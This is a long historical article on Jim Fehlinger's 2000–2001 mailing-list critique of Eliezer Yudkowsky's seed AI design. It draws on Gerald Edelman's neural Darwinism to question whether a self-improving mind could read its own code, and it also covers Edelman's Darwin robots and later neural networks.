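# Jim Fehlinger's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Friendly AI program

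## The people, the mailing lists and the two design documents

In 2000 and 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a computer programmer interested in brain science, argued on an Internet mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky was designing artificial intelligence (AI) around an outdated picture of the mind. Yudkowsky, then about twenty, was publishing plans for a program that would understand and rewrite its own code until it surpassed human intelligence. He wanted the program to act for people's benefit, and he called an AI designed to do this a Friendly AI. Fehlinger's doubts came largely from the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman, who held that minds grow by selection and are not programmed. If Edelman was right, a mind might have no code of the kind Yudkowsky's program was supposed to rewrite.

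Fehlinger's posts criticized Yudkowsky's plan for building the AI. Yudkowsky's longer text on making it friendly came out at the very end of the exchange, and no known post by Fehlinger discusses it. Yudkowsky meant the friendliness work to build on the earlier plan, so an objection to the plan could matter for both, but Fehlinger never made that connection in public.

### The Extropians, SL4 and the Singularity Institute

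The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to escape the ordinary limits of human lifespan, body and intelligence. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel traced the movement to the philosopher Max More, who with a friend published fifty copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The e-mail list followed in 1991. Goertzel reported that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish government or come close to it, and he wrote with some unease about this mixture of transhumanism and anti-government politics. The 2023 forum post *a double feature on the extropians* lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as prominent members.

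Yudkowsky also ran his own mailing list, SL4, for people who already took smarter-than-human machines seriously. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling people find ideas about the future. In October 2000 he mentioned that he and Goertzel had traded comments on Friendly AI on the list. Goertzel expected an AI to gain intelligence slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely, and he wanted a design that could survive one even if Goertzel turned out to be right.

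According to Goertzel, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence grew out of discussions on another of Yudkowsky's lists. The "Singularity" in its name is the point at which artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence. While other Extropians worked toward longer lives or molecular machines, Yudkowsky thought the best course was to build a computer smarter than its makers and let it solve those problems. In 2001 he signed his posts as the institute's research fellow, and its website carried his design documents. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which reissued his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an update to his ideas about friendliness.

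### A seed AI and its sense for code

Yudkowsky called the machine he had in mind a seed AI. Its programmers would need to write only a modest intelligence, rather than a superhuman one, as long as it could understand its own program well enough to improve it. Each improved version would be better at improving itself, and the cycle would carry the AI beyond what its programmers could have written by hand.

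*Coding a Transhuman AI* (CaTAI) was the design document for this machine. Fehlinger discussed versions 2.0a and 2.2, and his *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* (2001) reproduces several pages of extracts from version 2.2. In one extract, Yudkowsky contrasts "a mighty oak tree" with the "humble seed" that he thought programmers should try to make.

CaTAI began from Yudkowsky's view that older AI programs failed because they had no senses underlying their words. A classical program might represent a light bulb by a single token in the programming language LISP, connected to light bulbs only by its name, "light-bulb". Yudkowsky pointed out that people are born without any experience of butterflies, but the visual cortex they are born with lets them see and remember butterflies. He thought an AI would likewise need equivalents of the visual and auditory cortex, and would have to build its abstract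 thoughts on these through layers of concepts made of what CaTAI called mindstuff.

One of the proposed senses, the "codic cortex", has no human counterpart. It was to be "a sensory modality devoted to code", comparable to the visual cortex. A human programmer reads a program as text and slowly reasons out what it will do. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to perceive programs as directly as people see a chair, which the visual system recognizes before any reasoning starts. The AI would have instincts about code, draw higher-level concepts from it, and picture the whole of whatever a program described. Since the AI was itself a program, it could also use this sense to look at itself.

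According to CaTAI, natural selection tuned the human mind over millions of years, and a seed AI would have no such history. Yudkowsky offered two substitutes. The AI could adjust its own algorithms, or it could deliberately take over some of the processes that run automatically in people. Both require a mind that can inspect its own workings and change them on purpose. He expected the AI to start with a stiff, "crystalline" skeleton of abilities supplied by the programmers and to loosen it into flexible thought through self-improvement. He also wrote that even a perfect copy of human mental functions might only "burble for the first year", as infants do.

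The idea had one partial precedent in Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Its rules of thumb were pieces of LISP code, and some of them spliced or mutated others. In CaTAI, Yudkowsky called Eurisko, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, but granted that it had no general intelligence and was far from able to rework itself completely. Fehlinger therefore had no machine to test, and could only ask whether the design fitted what he knew of the only kind of general intelligence that existed.

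A companion text covered what the AI should want. Yudkowsky had put CaTAI aside in September 2000 to write "a small subpaper". Yudkowsky (2001) released a first version for comment on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and it ran to 740 kilobytes, against 360 for all the rest of CaTAI. This became *Creating Friendly AI*, or CFAI, which Yudkowsky's abstract to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* says describes the design features and cognitive architecture of a benevolent AI. The design centred on a goal system with friendliness as its only top-level goal. Alex_Altair's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, explains that in this system even self-improvement is worth pursuing only because it serves that goal.

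The chapters of the April version of CFAI were still numbered 4.1 to 4.5, as the fourth part of CaTAI, so the two documents were formally one when the text appeared. Later readers, who read CFAI as a separate book, could easily miss how closely Yudkowsky had tied it to the design that Fehlinger was disputing.

### Jim Fehlinger

Fehlinger never claimed to be an expert. He had worked at a software start-up in the 1980s. In June 2000 he explained Edelman's theory to the list in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (1 of 6)* (Fehlinger, 2000), and warned readers that he was a computer programmer, not a neurobiologist. He had discovered Edelman eight years earlier through *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, a book for general readers. The scope of the theory impressed him, but he often couldn't follow the prose. He told the list that he owned two of Edelman's specialist books but had mostly not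 read them, and he named some of Edelman's critics. The following April he called himself an amateur, "and worse than that", a dilettante.

Fehlinger did not come to the list as an opponent. In his earliest post to have turned up, *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)*, from July 1999, Fehlinger (1999) recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* had seriously suggested that a technological upheaval like the one in Vernor Vinge's science fiction might be near. The passage that stayed with him described moving a human mind gradually from brain to machine without a break in consciousness. The idea still appealed to him in May 2001, weeks after the dispute. When asked in effect whether he would give up his body to live as software in the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, he answered "almost certainly", as long as the procedure did not simply make a copy of him.

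He had admired Yudkowsky, too. In February 2001, Fehlinger (2001) told the list in *Kurzweil has street cred, it seems* that he had found Yudkowsky's web essays "fabulous" when he came across them early in 1997. He had tried to get other people to read them "with no success at all", and he apologised to Yudkowsky for this. He was now having better luck with an article by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which he thought was easier for newcomers.

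Fehlinger also read critics of the Extropians' ideas. In November 2000, in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, Fehlinger (2000) pointed the list to "One Half of a Manifesto", an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier attacked a family of ideas, then popular among his colleagues, that he called "cybernetic totalism". They were much the same ideas that the Extropians discussed. Fehlinger's post is a few lines long and takes no side, so it doesn't show that he agreed with Lanier, though he clearly thought the list should hear the criticism.

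In later years he commented regularly, and much more harshly, on Amor Mundi, an anti-transhumanist blog by the rhetoric teacher Dale Carrico. In a comment on the January 2008 post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, he recalled that Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* had swept him along in 1997, but that by the time CaTAI came out he saw Yudkowsky's ideas as "a pastiche of half-baked fragments".

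Fehlinger's posts from 2000 and 2001 only partly match that memory. In April 2001 he told Yudkowsky that CaTAI was confused and explained why, but he first apologized in case the criticism seemed impertinent, and two days later he urged Yudkowsky not to give up. The posts contain none of the contempt he expressed in 2008. They are better evidence of what he argued at the time than his recollection seven years later.

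### The exchange, by date

The Extropians archive preserves the following sequence.

- 19 June 2000: Fehlinger posts a six-part essay on Edelman, which had begun as a review of Edelman's latest book with Giulio Tononi, *A Universe of Consciousness*. In the last part Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (6 of 6)*, turns to CaTAI and doubts whether a codic cortex is a sense in any usual meaning of the word.
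- 12 April 2001: Fehlinger opens a new thread with his extracts from CaTAI 2.2 and asks whether its author takes language to be the stuff of intelligence or a by-product of it. He finds hints of both views. Yudkowsky replies about three hours later that he must be a "post-post-cognitivist" and that he is well out of that old debate.
- 14 April 2001: Fehlinger objects that nobody who hopes to contribute to AI can afford to be out of it. Yudkowsky answers the same day. That night Fehlinger writes once more, this time to the programmer Hal Finney, on whether animals bring a lifetime's experience to each moment as people do. (He thinks that vertebrates do.)
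- 18 April 2001: Yudkowsky announces the Friendly AI text shortly before noon. In the evening Yudkowsky returns to the thread to answer a footnote from Fehlinger's post of 12 April, about the wish to rid AI of human emotional weakness.

The writer Damien Broderick had praised the June 2000 essay, and Fehlinger thanked him and called Edelman's work "probably a must-read" for anyone with a serious interest in AI. In April, Broderick said that Fehlinger's new post had helped him pin down a problem he had long felt in Yudkowsky's outlines. Yudkowsky replied that he could not tell what the problem was and asked for something more specific.

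Fehlinger kept returning to the subject in the ten months between the essay and the April thread. In March 2001, in *A pocket of Edelman in a James P. Hogan book*, Fehlinger (2001) reported finding traces of the theory in a science-fiction thriller. At the end of that month he joined an argument over analog and digital computing, and on 2 April he quoted in it from John McCrone's *Going Inside*, which he had bought about a week before. He used both the argument and the book in his post of 12 April, which quotes McCrone at length and compares Yudkowsky's need for source code with some list members' conviction that an AI had to be digital. Some of what reads in April as a settled scientific consensus therefore reached Fehlinger through a popular book he had owned for under three weeks.

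He seems to have dropped out of the thread after 14 April. No reply from him to Yudkowsky's message of 18 April has come to light, and it is unclear whether he read the new text. He was still on the list in early May, when he wrote cheerfully about *Diaspora* and, in *Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001), about discovering that Perry Metzger, an acquaintance of his friends, had founded the Extropians list.

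SL4 would have been the natural place for a critique of CFAI, and other people did discuss the book there. A June 2002 thread titled *QUES: CFAI* covered questions about it, including why it tied friendliness to what people themselves want. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard criticized the institute's analysis there. His first complaint, as quoted in Yudkowsky's reply (2003), was that it overlooked the part politics must play in making AI safe. No SL4 post by Fehlinger is known from these years, though the archive is large and one could still surface. In July 1996, More announced in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) that posts were now appearing in the Extropians archive. The archive therefore lacks the list's first five years, but those were well before Fehlinger's first known post.

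Fehlinger's only known statement about Yudkowsky's work on friendliness comes from the blog comments of 2008. When another reader brought up CFAI and admitted that he had not read it yet, Fehlinger replied that he had not bothered with "Friendly AI" either.

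## Fehlinger's case from Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain

Edelman shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on the immune system, and his theory of the brain borrows an idea from it. The body already has an enormous stock of different antibodies, and when a new germ arrives, it makes many more of the ones that happen to fit rather than designing a new one. Biologists call this selection. Edelman thought brains come to recognize things in a similar way, and most of Fehlinger's six-part essay of June 2000 explains how.

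### From varied circuits to categories

In *Neural Darwinism*, a review of his own theory, Edelman (1993) began with two facts that he thought other accounts of the brain could not handle. First, animals are born into a world that obeys the laws of physics but is not already divided into the objects and events that matter to them. Second, brains of the same species differ in their fine wiring far more than any engineer would tolerate in a machine. Edelman proposed that this variation explains how animals cope with the lack of ready-made categories.

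The variety begins in the embryo. Nerve cells multiply, migrate and compete for connections, and in some regions up to 70 percent of them die. The survivors form what Edelman called neuronal groups, clusters of 50 to 10,000 cells that are more densely connected to one another than to cells outside the group. Chance plays a large part in this, as Fehlinger explained, so even identical twins have differently wired brains. Within one brain, many groups with different wiring can do roughly the same job. Edelman called this "degeneracy" and regarded it as the raw material for learning.

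Learning then works on connections that mostly exist already. When groups of nerve cells repeatedly fire together, the synapses (junctions) between them grow stronger, and a similar signal becomes more likely to trigger the same pattern of firing. The brain amplifies some of its existing circuits, but the circuits don't reproduce as organisms do in Darwin's theory.

Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (2 of 6)*, described the simplest way this could produce a category. Two of the brain's maps, say one for sight and one for touch, each receive their own signals from the world, and many two-way connections join them. Suppose an animal runs a paw along an edge while looking at it. Groups in both maps fire together, and the connections between those groups strengthen. Later, the sight of a similar edge will tend to set off the touch pattern as well. The animal now treats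 edges as one kind of thing, although nobody has told it what an edge is. The borders of the category stay fuzzy and shift with experience. Edelman called the two-way signaling "reentry". He thought real perception needed many maps at once, together with body movements that keep changing what the senses pick up.

This process alone would accumulate correlations without any of them mattering to the animal. Edelman used the term "value" for what makes some of them matter. Old structures deep in the brain send fibers to most of the rest, and when something pleasant, painful or new happens, they release chemicals that affect which synapses change. Evolution has set these responses in advance, but each animal still has to form its own categories. Fehlinger quoted Edelman as writing, "Categorization is not the same as value, but occurs on value."

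In an instructional system, the designer decides the categories beforehand and builds or programs the parts to match. Engineers design a digital computer, for example, to switch between fixed states and ignore small variations in its components, and the programmer decides what its symbols mean. Edelman argued that a brain built this way would need a little person inside it to assign and read the codes.

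Edelman did not think that this ruled out thinking machines. Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (3 of 6)*, reproduced Edelman's method for simulating selection on an ordinary computer. The programmers simulate a nervous system with plenty of random variation and, separately, a world in which unpredictable things happen. They let the two interact without passing any information between them in advance, and "see what happens". They write the rules for how the simulated cells work, but don't specify what the cells end up doing.

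### A robot with values and no goals

Edelman's group built a series of such machines, all named Darwin. Darwin III was simulated entirely on a supercomputer. It had a movable eye, an arm with four joints, and a value that Edelman worded as "seeing is better than not seeing". In practice, this value was a rule that strengthened whichever synapses had been active just before the center of the retina received strong stimulation. The rule contained no instructions for following an object, but with experience the eye came to follow moving objects and the arm to reach for them. No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, but they tended to converge on similar behavior. When the researchers removed the values, the convergence disappeared.

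Darwin IV used the same kind of simulated nervous system to control a real machine. The machine was a wheeled device about a meter high, with a camera, a magnetic snout and some built-in reflexes, and it moved among colored blocks. Touching a block with the snout produced a value signal, and after a series of contacts the robot sorted the blocks by how they reflected light, wherever they lay. Edelman reported that it did not sort them when the value circuits were cut.

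In Scientific American's *My Testy Encounter with the Late, Great Gerald Edelman*, the science journalist John Horgan describes watching Darwin IV in June 1992 as it left blue blocks alone and carried red ones to a box. Horgan asked what its end goal was. Edelman replied that it had none: "We have given it values. Blue is bad, red is good." He said that values were general and goals were specific.

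Fehlinger's essay quotes this exchange from Horgan's book *The End of Science* and takes from it the slogan for his objection to Yudkowsky. The slogan is slightly misleading, because in Edelman's published description the robot received value signals through its snout and had to learn which blocks went with which signal. If the designers had literally wired in "blue is bad", they would have given the robot one of its categories.

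### Choosing values for program code

Fehlinger began with what Yudkowsky and Edelman shared, and did not offer Edelman's theory as a refutation of CaTAI. Yudkowsky had written that AI designs made surprisingly little use of neuroscience, and Edelman had the same complaint about cognitive science. Fehlinger also quoted at length from CaTAI's attack on classical AI and its bare LISP tokens. Yudkowsky held that any cognition with a provably correct implementation was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. Edelman would probably have agreed with most of this criticism.

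But the word "coding" in CaTAI's title had "an awfully top-down ring" for Fehlinger, and the codic cortex, the AI's proposed sense for program code, bothered him more. If it was to be a sense in Edelman's meaning, it needed values. He wondered how anyone could choose them "without instantly facing all the difficulties of traditional AI", and in a more concentrated form, since this robot was not going to sweep floors. It was going to write a program for a newer robot that could program better than it did. Going from "Blue is bad, red is good" to "COBOL is bad, Java is good" seemed to him "a bit of a leap". (COBOL was an old language for business software, and Java a fashionable newer one.)

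He did not elaborate, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A value has to be simple enough for a circuit to register without understanding anything. Whether one program is better than another usually depends on what the program is for, and judging that is part of the intelligence the AI was supposed to acquire. Designers who wired in the judgment would be defining the AI's categories by hand, as in classical AI.

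Yudkowsky answered Fehlinger in less than two hours, after only skimming the essay. He accepted the charge of "top-down", since CaTAI was meant to let programmers know what they were doing as they wrote each line. He denied stretching the idea of a sense. He argued that human programmers have to reason consciously about code because they lack the right cortex, like people who regain their sight after long blindness and have to reason about what they see. A codic cortex would only perceive code, and COBOL style and Java style would look as different to it as a smooth texture and a wavy one. The AI could start by perceiving a single function and would not have to redesign itself first. The programmers would code the sense, train the AI's concepts on it, and then teach the AI to think.

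This answers the joke better than the argument behind it. A sense that only perceives does not need to prefer Java, and Yudkowsky (2000) had said a month earlier, in *What is a codic cortex?*, that such a sense might notice elegance in a program without having elegance as a goal. But Edelman held that animals needed values in order to form stable categories in the first place. Yudkowsky's first step, coding the modality, is also instruction in Edelman's sense. So the disagreement came down to whether programmers could write a working sense by hand, and in 2000 neither man could point to a machine that settled it.

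### The selectional penalty

If intelligence did depend on selection, a computer might still imitate it, though inefficiently. Edelman thought the brain's work depended on its fine, irregular structure, which a computer with simpler, more uniform parts would have to simulate. Fehlinger called the computing power lost to this simulation the "selectional penalty", and he used figures from CaTAI to ask whether anyone would have enough computing power to make up for it.

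CaTAI described a one-kilogram computer made of molecular parts, with 10¹² processors each performing 10⁹ operations a second, for a total of 10²¹. This is 10,000 times Yudkowsky's estimate of about 10¹⁷ operations a second for the human brain. Fehlinger suggested that with such hardware it might be practical to use all of that extra capacity to simulate the brain's fine structure.

Yudkowsky's figure for the brain does not quite follow from the numbers he gave with it. He assumed 100 trillion synapses firing 200 times a second, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a fifth of his total. The spare factor would then be 50,000. But Edelman's count, which Fehlinger quoted earlier in the essay, gives the cortex alone about a million billion (10¹⁵) connections, ten times as many. At the same firing rate, that makes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and a spare factor of 5,000. Yudkowsky's rounded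 figure lies between the two, so the discrepancy matters little.

A more serious limitation is that 10,000 measures the hardware's spare capacity, and nobody knew how much of that capacity the simulation would need. Fehlinger said this was a matter for experiment. The calculation also counts only one operation each time a synapse fires, while Edelman believed that the brain's many chemical messengers greatly multiplied the circuits it could form.

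Fehlinger thought the first conscious artifacts might avoid the penalty by using living tissue, perhaps genetically engineered, whose cells could multiply and wire themselves together. He doubted that this would appeal to the Extropians because, he wrote, they wanted to leave their squishy bodies, not move into "even ickier ones".

### Edelman's critics and Fehlinger's own doubts

Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, gave considerable space to Edelman's critics. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after helping to discover the structure of DNA, accused Edelman of hiding unoriginal ideas behind a "smoke screen of jargon". He saw little evidence for neuronal groups and no useful comparison between natural selection and the developing brain. He pointed out that reentry explains little by itself, because it is hard to find a pathway in the brain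 that does not eventually lead back to where it started. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that Edelman's model was a neural network and that reentry was feedback, whatever Edelman called them. In Dennett's view, nobody would know what reentrant circuits could do until someone built them into a complete working model of a mind.

Edelman replied that critics such as Crick misunderstood selection. As evidence for neuronal groups, he cited recordings showing that neighboring cells in a cat's visual cortex fired in synchrony while the cat watched a moving bar. He also insisted that reentry differs from feedback, because feedback corrects errors along a fixed channel, while reentry runs both ways along many channels at once and has no preset function.

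Much of Crick's attack could be right without weakening Fehlinger's case against CaTAI. That case needs only the claim that a mind's categories grow out of experience under simple biases, which does not depend on clusters of a particular size or on the comparison with Darwin. Dennett's point bears more directly on Fehlinger's case. If Darwin IV was an ordinary neural network running on an ordinary computer, then a program can perform selection, and a programmer like Yudkowsky could build it into an AI.

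Fehlinger himself found Edelman's account of movement vague and saw "an element of the deus ex machina" in the step from perceptions to concepts. Damien Broderick, who had also read Edelman, thanked Fehlinger for what he fairly called a "fine (and somewhat critical) summary".

Fehlinger's most important doubt was about where selection ends and instruction begins. Evolution supplies an animal's body and values, but human designers choose both for a simulation, along with the size and variety of its circuits. Fehlinger asked at what point a value becomes so specific that setting it amounts to programming a category. He thought people could find out only by building such systems and watching them. He also expected commercial designers to take the shortcut of programming categories, because it would be cheaper and no venture capitalist would pay extra for "the seed of a 'soul'".

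That admission weakens the objection about COBOL and Java, because the preference Fehlinger mocked is a very specific one. A value such as "a program that finishes is better than one that crashes" would be much closer to "seeing is better than not seeing", and a machine could register it without understanding the program. Fehlinger did not consider such values, and by his own standard only an experiment could have shown whether they were enough.

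### Later robots and trained networks

Edelman's institute went on building robots. Krichmar (2018), one of the builders, describes several in his memoir *Neurorobotics*. Darwin VII, with about 20,000 simulated neurons and nearly 500,000 synapses, formed perceptual categories and learned associations between sights and sounds. Edelman described similar learning in an interview for Web of Stories, though he attributed it to Darwin IV. That robot found blocks with blobs bad-tasting and striped ones good-tasting, and came to avoid the first and pick up the second "all on its own without instruction".

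Darwin X had a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and used it to find a hidden platform in a room. The researchers ran it nine times with slightly different wiring. It learned the task every time, but never in quite the same way. Its successor, Darwin XI, could still find its way through a maze when they disabled one or more of its senses.

These results support Edelman on degeneracy and show that networks guided by values can form useful categories. They provide little evidence about general intelligence. Darwin X had about 1.5 million synapses, roughly a 67-millionth of Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain, and none of these robots dealt with anything as abstract as a computer program. Audiences used to ask Krichmar why the robots needed so many neurons, since much smaller networks could produce similar behavior.

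Today's deep neural networks come from a different line of research, which Edelman disdained. When Horgan objected that neural networks also learn without specific instructions, Edelman answered that their designers still have to define the input and the output. A typical deep network starts with random connection strengths, which training adjusts to reduce a measured error. Nobody programs its internal categories, so it does not fit Fehlinger's description of an instructional system. But Edelman wrote that synapses in Darwin III strengthened according to the robot's own values and not according to an error that an outside observer supplied, and by that test a trained network is not selectional either.

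Edelman and his co-author Giulio Tononi conjectured that there were only two fundamental kinds of system, selectional ones and Turing machines, which work by logic. They wrote that finding a third way of patterning thought would be "a momentous occasion in the history of philosophy", a passage Fehlinger (2000) quoted in the fourth part of his essay. Trained networks may not be a third way, since they run on digital computers, as the Darwin robots' nervous systems did. But they do show that Edelman's distinction conflated whether a designer defines the categories with whether the signal that shapes them comes from outside.

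Language models also offer a way around the problem of values for code. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections that include computer programs. Their designers set that target but did not have to define good style or build a special sense for code, and the models learned to write working programs. Fehlinger was right that the categories did not have to come from a programmer, but he was too pessimistic about finding a simple signal to learn them from, because people had already written a vast amount of code that could supply one.

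## Does a self-improving AI need source code it can read?

In June 2000 Fehlinger asked how a machine could learn to judge program code. By April 2001 a question about language had led him to a more basic doubt about whether a mind contains anything like program code at all.

### Words and the listener's past

Most of the well-known AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s took in sentences, formulas or strings of symbols and produced more of the same. Fehlinger saw Cyc as the last big project of this kind. In it, Lenat tried to give a computer common sense by entering statements about the world in formal logic. Cyc's knowledge was a web of sentences on the same level as its input and output. Fehlinger called the assumption behind such programs cognitivism, and he asked whether anyone on the list still believed that an AI could operate "in a purely linguistic domain".

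Fehlinger drew his case against it largely from McCrone's *Going Inside*, which reports the views of the neurobiologist Walter Freeman. Freeman held that the brain draws on its whole past at every moment. A word by itself is only "a puff of air", McCrone wrote, but hearing it takes the listener to a particular spot in memory. On this view, the listener has a body, brain and experiences similar enough to the speaker's to recreate a close enough state of mind, so the sentence doesn't have to contain that state.

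Edelman and Tononi called their more technical version complexity matching. Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. A stimulus may share very little of it with a brain, yet greatly change how much the brain's parts share with one another. Complexity matching is the resulting change in the brain's complexity. In their example, a Chinese character sends the same pattern of light to everyone's eyes, but it means something only to people whose past encounters with Chinese have shaped their brains to respond to it.

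Fehlinger compared words to raisins in a muffin. The raisins occupy only a few of the muffin's many points, and only the batter holds them in position. This is a good argument against Cyc, which had statements but no equivalent of the batter. It does not rule out a computer program that supplies the batter. A program that simulates nerve cells, for example, contains no sentences about the world. For the argument to apply to CaTAI, Fehlinger had to show that Yudkowsky's code would be more like Cyc's statements than like such a simulation.

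### Passages on both sides

Fehlinger tried to do this by sorting quotations from CaTAI. In one that he judged cognitivist, Yudkowsky wrote that people tend to phrase their solutions as code, and that he was suspicious of anyone who wanted to solve a problem with a neural net. "If you really understood the problem," he would think, "you wouldn't be using neural nets." In another passage, Yudkowsky warned that designers had to know the full requirements in advance, because a design that left no room for expectation or visualization might force them to start over.

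CaTAI also contains passages that Fehlinger could have used against Cyc. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who write down a deduction as a syllogism may not have reached it that way. They may have pictured the scene and seen the answer there. He also wanted concepts to average many small answers, so that the concepts could change without breaking.

Fehlinger found both views mixed together in CaTAI's discussion of mindstuff. Yudkowsky compared the AI's architecture to a structure of pipes and mindstuff to the liquid flowing through them. The AI's stored concepts would consist of mindstuff. He disliked neural networks for this purpose because they were hard to understand, debug or modify. He wanted mindstuff "that both human programmers and the AI can understand and manipulate", though he granted that expecting people to read it directly might be too much and could lead to brittle code. Elsewhere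 he wrote that evolution took millions of years to produce certain features of the human mind, whereas for an AI "you sit down and write the code". Fehlinger remarked that some people would consider anything one can sit down and write too high-level to be mindstuff. When CaTAI suggested that a seed AI might absorb human knowledge by surfing the Internet, Fehlinger repeated the word "knowledge" with a question mark.

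Some of this sorting is unfair, because designers can list what a mind must be able to do without supposing that it thinks in sentences. The mindstuff passage is better evidence. It requires a material rich enough to hold learned concepts and plain enough to edit, and none of the extracts explains how one material could be both.

Fehlinger believed the mixture arose because Yudkowsky had realized "at some level" that classical AI was in trouble, but could not let go of it because a self-improving AI needed source code for its codic cortex to examine. Without self-improvement there would be no Singularity, which Yudkowsky saw as the salvation of the human race. CaTAI compared the AI's eventual understanding of itself to that of a human researcher with access to his or her own "neural source code". Fehlinger asked what would follow if neural source code did not exist.

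He left the question open. If a mind's abilities lie in a vast number of connections that experience has shaped, a complete list of them would help the AI about as much as a list of synapse strengths would help a brain surgeon. The AI could still alter itself by trial and error, but it would lack the ability CaTAI's whole plan depended on, which was to examine its own workings and see which change would make it more intelligent.

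### Yudkowsky's layers

In his reply, Yudkowsky described the mind as a set of layers. Code makes up the sensory modalities, which supply the material for concepts. Concepts combine into thoughts, and thoughts make up problem-solving and the stream of consciousness. Classical AI, with its bare LISP tokens, had tried to build the upper layers without the lower ones.

Yudkowsky used the phrase "green hotdog" to show what language does in this scheme. The listener uses syntax to work out that "green" modifies "hotdog". The concept of a hotdog becomes active first, and the concept of green then changes it, producing a picture of a green hotdog in the visual cortex. Yudkowsky thought most of the representational power came from this picture. People can sometimes get by on pure deduction, but he held that they cannot learn new concepts without the ability to reconstruct sensory experience.

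This answers the charge of cognitivism well. Yudkowsky's account of a word is close to McCrone's, since in both a word calls up something in the listener that the word itself does not contain. When asked whether CaTAI was symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules, or connectionist AI, which uses networks of simple units, he answered with "a resounding 'No'" and called the choice one of the false dichotomies that had crippled the field.

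But he did not address the question about neural source code. If each layer behaves in its own way, an AI that reads the bottom layer may learn little about the top one. The closest thing to an answer is a May 2000 message in which Yudkowsky suggested how a codic cortex might perceive a program. It could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and build a statistical picture of what the line does. Because this method relies on watching behavior, it might work on code that is hard to read. But it still assumes that the program divides into lines with separate jobs, and a brain does not obviously divide that way.

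Damien Broderick thought the answer might lie in Hopfield networks. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its units and, when given part of a pattern, settles into the whole. About twelve years earlier, Broderick had argued in his doctoral dissertation that these networks were the most plausible models of the mind then available. Yudkowsky replied that they were fine for a "monolayer problem" but lacked the structure to visualize a triangular light bulb. Hardly anyone has seen one, so a person can't recall it and has to impose one concept on another.

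Anders Sandberg, who was building neural models of memory, joined in on 14 April. He agreed that a single Hopfield network was "rather boring", but said that they became interesting when researchers connected several to each other and to other kinds of network. He thought it might be possible to get a network to imagine a triangular light bulb, although it would be hard to make it keep track of which features belonged together. Image generators, which are trained networks, now draw such objects from a written description. Sandberg's point implies that a mind could have all of Yudkowsky's layers and still consist of trained networks instead of handwritten code.

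### "Too static"

In his rejoinder of 14 April, Fehlinger accepted that the choice between symbolic and connectionist AI was not the point. He complained instead that the layers were "too static" and came dangerously close to the LISP-token fallacy that Yudkowsky had ridiculed.

He explained this with several pages from McCrone. A computer keeps each piece of information in its own compartment, where it stays the same until something changes it, but McCrone wrote that information in the brain has to develop. A cell or a map reaches a meaningful state only after activity across the whole brain has settled, and by then that state reflects the rest of the brain as much as the original stimulus. The brain has levels, but they emerge from unstable activity, and each depends on the levels above it as well as those below.

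Yudkowsky answered, "Static?!" He said his model had four layers of behavior above the code. Some of the behavior in them would be emergent and some deliberate, and no layer merely copied the one beneath it. This answers the charge that the model was rigid, but not McCrone's point about influence running in both directions. Yudkowsky addressed that point properly only in a later paper.

He explained more persuasively why the debate irritated him. He had read the main arguments about symbols and minds at about fifteen, and he thought that people on all sides hung "enormous weights of functionality" on the few bits of the mind they knew about, whether LISP tokens or Hopfield networks. He called this the Physicist's Paradigm, the idea that one major trick has to be the answer. He thought AI would take "lots and lots of major tricks", and he ranked the role of symbols among the ten most important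 things he knew about AI, but not the top five. He would add another layer to the model if it turned out to need one.

Fehlinger also personally warned Yudkowsky to guard against his "burning desire to find a rocket fuel" for a runaway Singularity. The motive might be laudable, Fehlinger said, but the truth had to come first. Yudkowsky replied that the argument could also support the opposite conclusion. Because he already believed that building an AI would save the human race, he had no need to treat his theories about AI as morally important, and he could change them at will. He got his "kicks" from imagining the outcome, and tried not to become attached to any hypothesis that predicted it, or even to the hypothesis that it was possible. He credited this detachment with at least a third of his "lead over the rest of the pack".

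Fehlinger was worried about a requirement that any of Yudkowsky's theories would have to meet if the AI was to improve itself: readable code. Yudkowsky could have discarded every detail of CaTAI and still insisted on it, so his reply would only answer a charge that he was defending a pet theory. But CaTAI also gave an ordinary engineering reason for wanting readable code, which is that programmers find neural networks hard to debug. We can't tell from the posts whether this reason or his hope for a Singularity mattered more to him, and the design could be sound either way.

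Fehlinger conceded in the same message that some enormous computer might one day simulate everything McCrone described. The simulation's source code would describe how simulated cells behave, but it would reveal almost nothing about what the mind knew. The dispute was therefore more about whether anyone, including the mind itself, could understand the mind by reading its program than about whether a mind could run on a computer.

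### Learning by being told

Hal Finney and Fehlinger also disagreed in the thread, without Yudkowsky's involvement, about a question that turned out to matter a great deal for AI. Finney doubted that communication depends as heavily on shared experience as Fehlinger believed. He argued that newborn colts run with the herd within hours, so much of what a brain brings to each moment must come from its genes. He also pointed out that people with paralyzed bodies have still developed full language skills. He concluded that one can learn enough about the world "by being told". Cyc appeared to have failed, but perhaps only because formal logic was the wrong way to represent what people told it.

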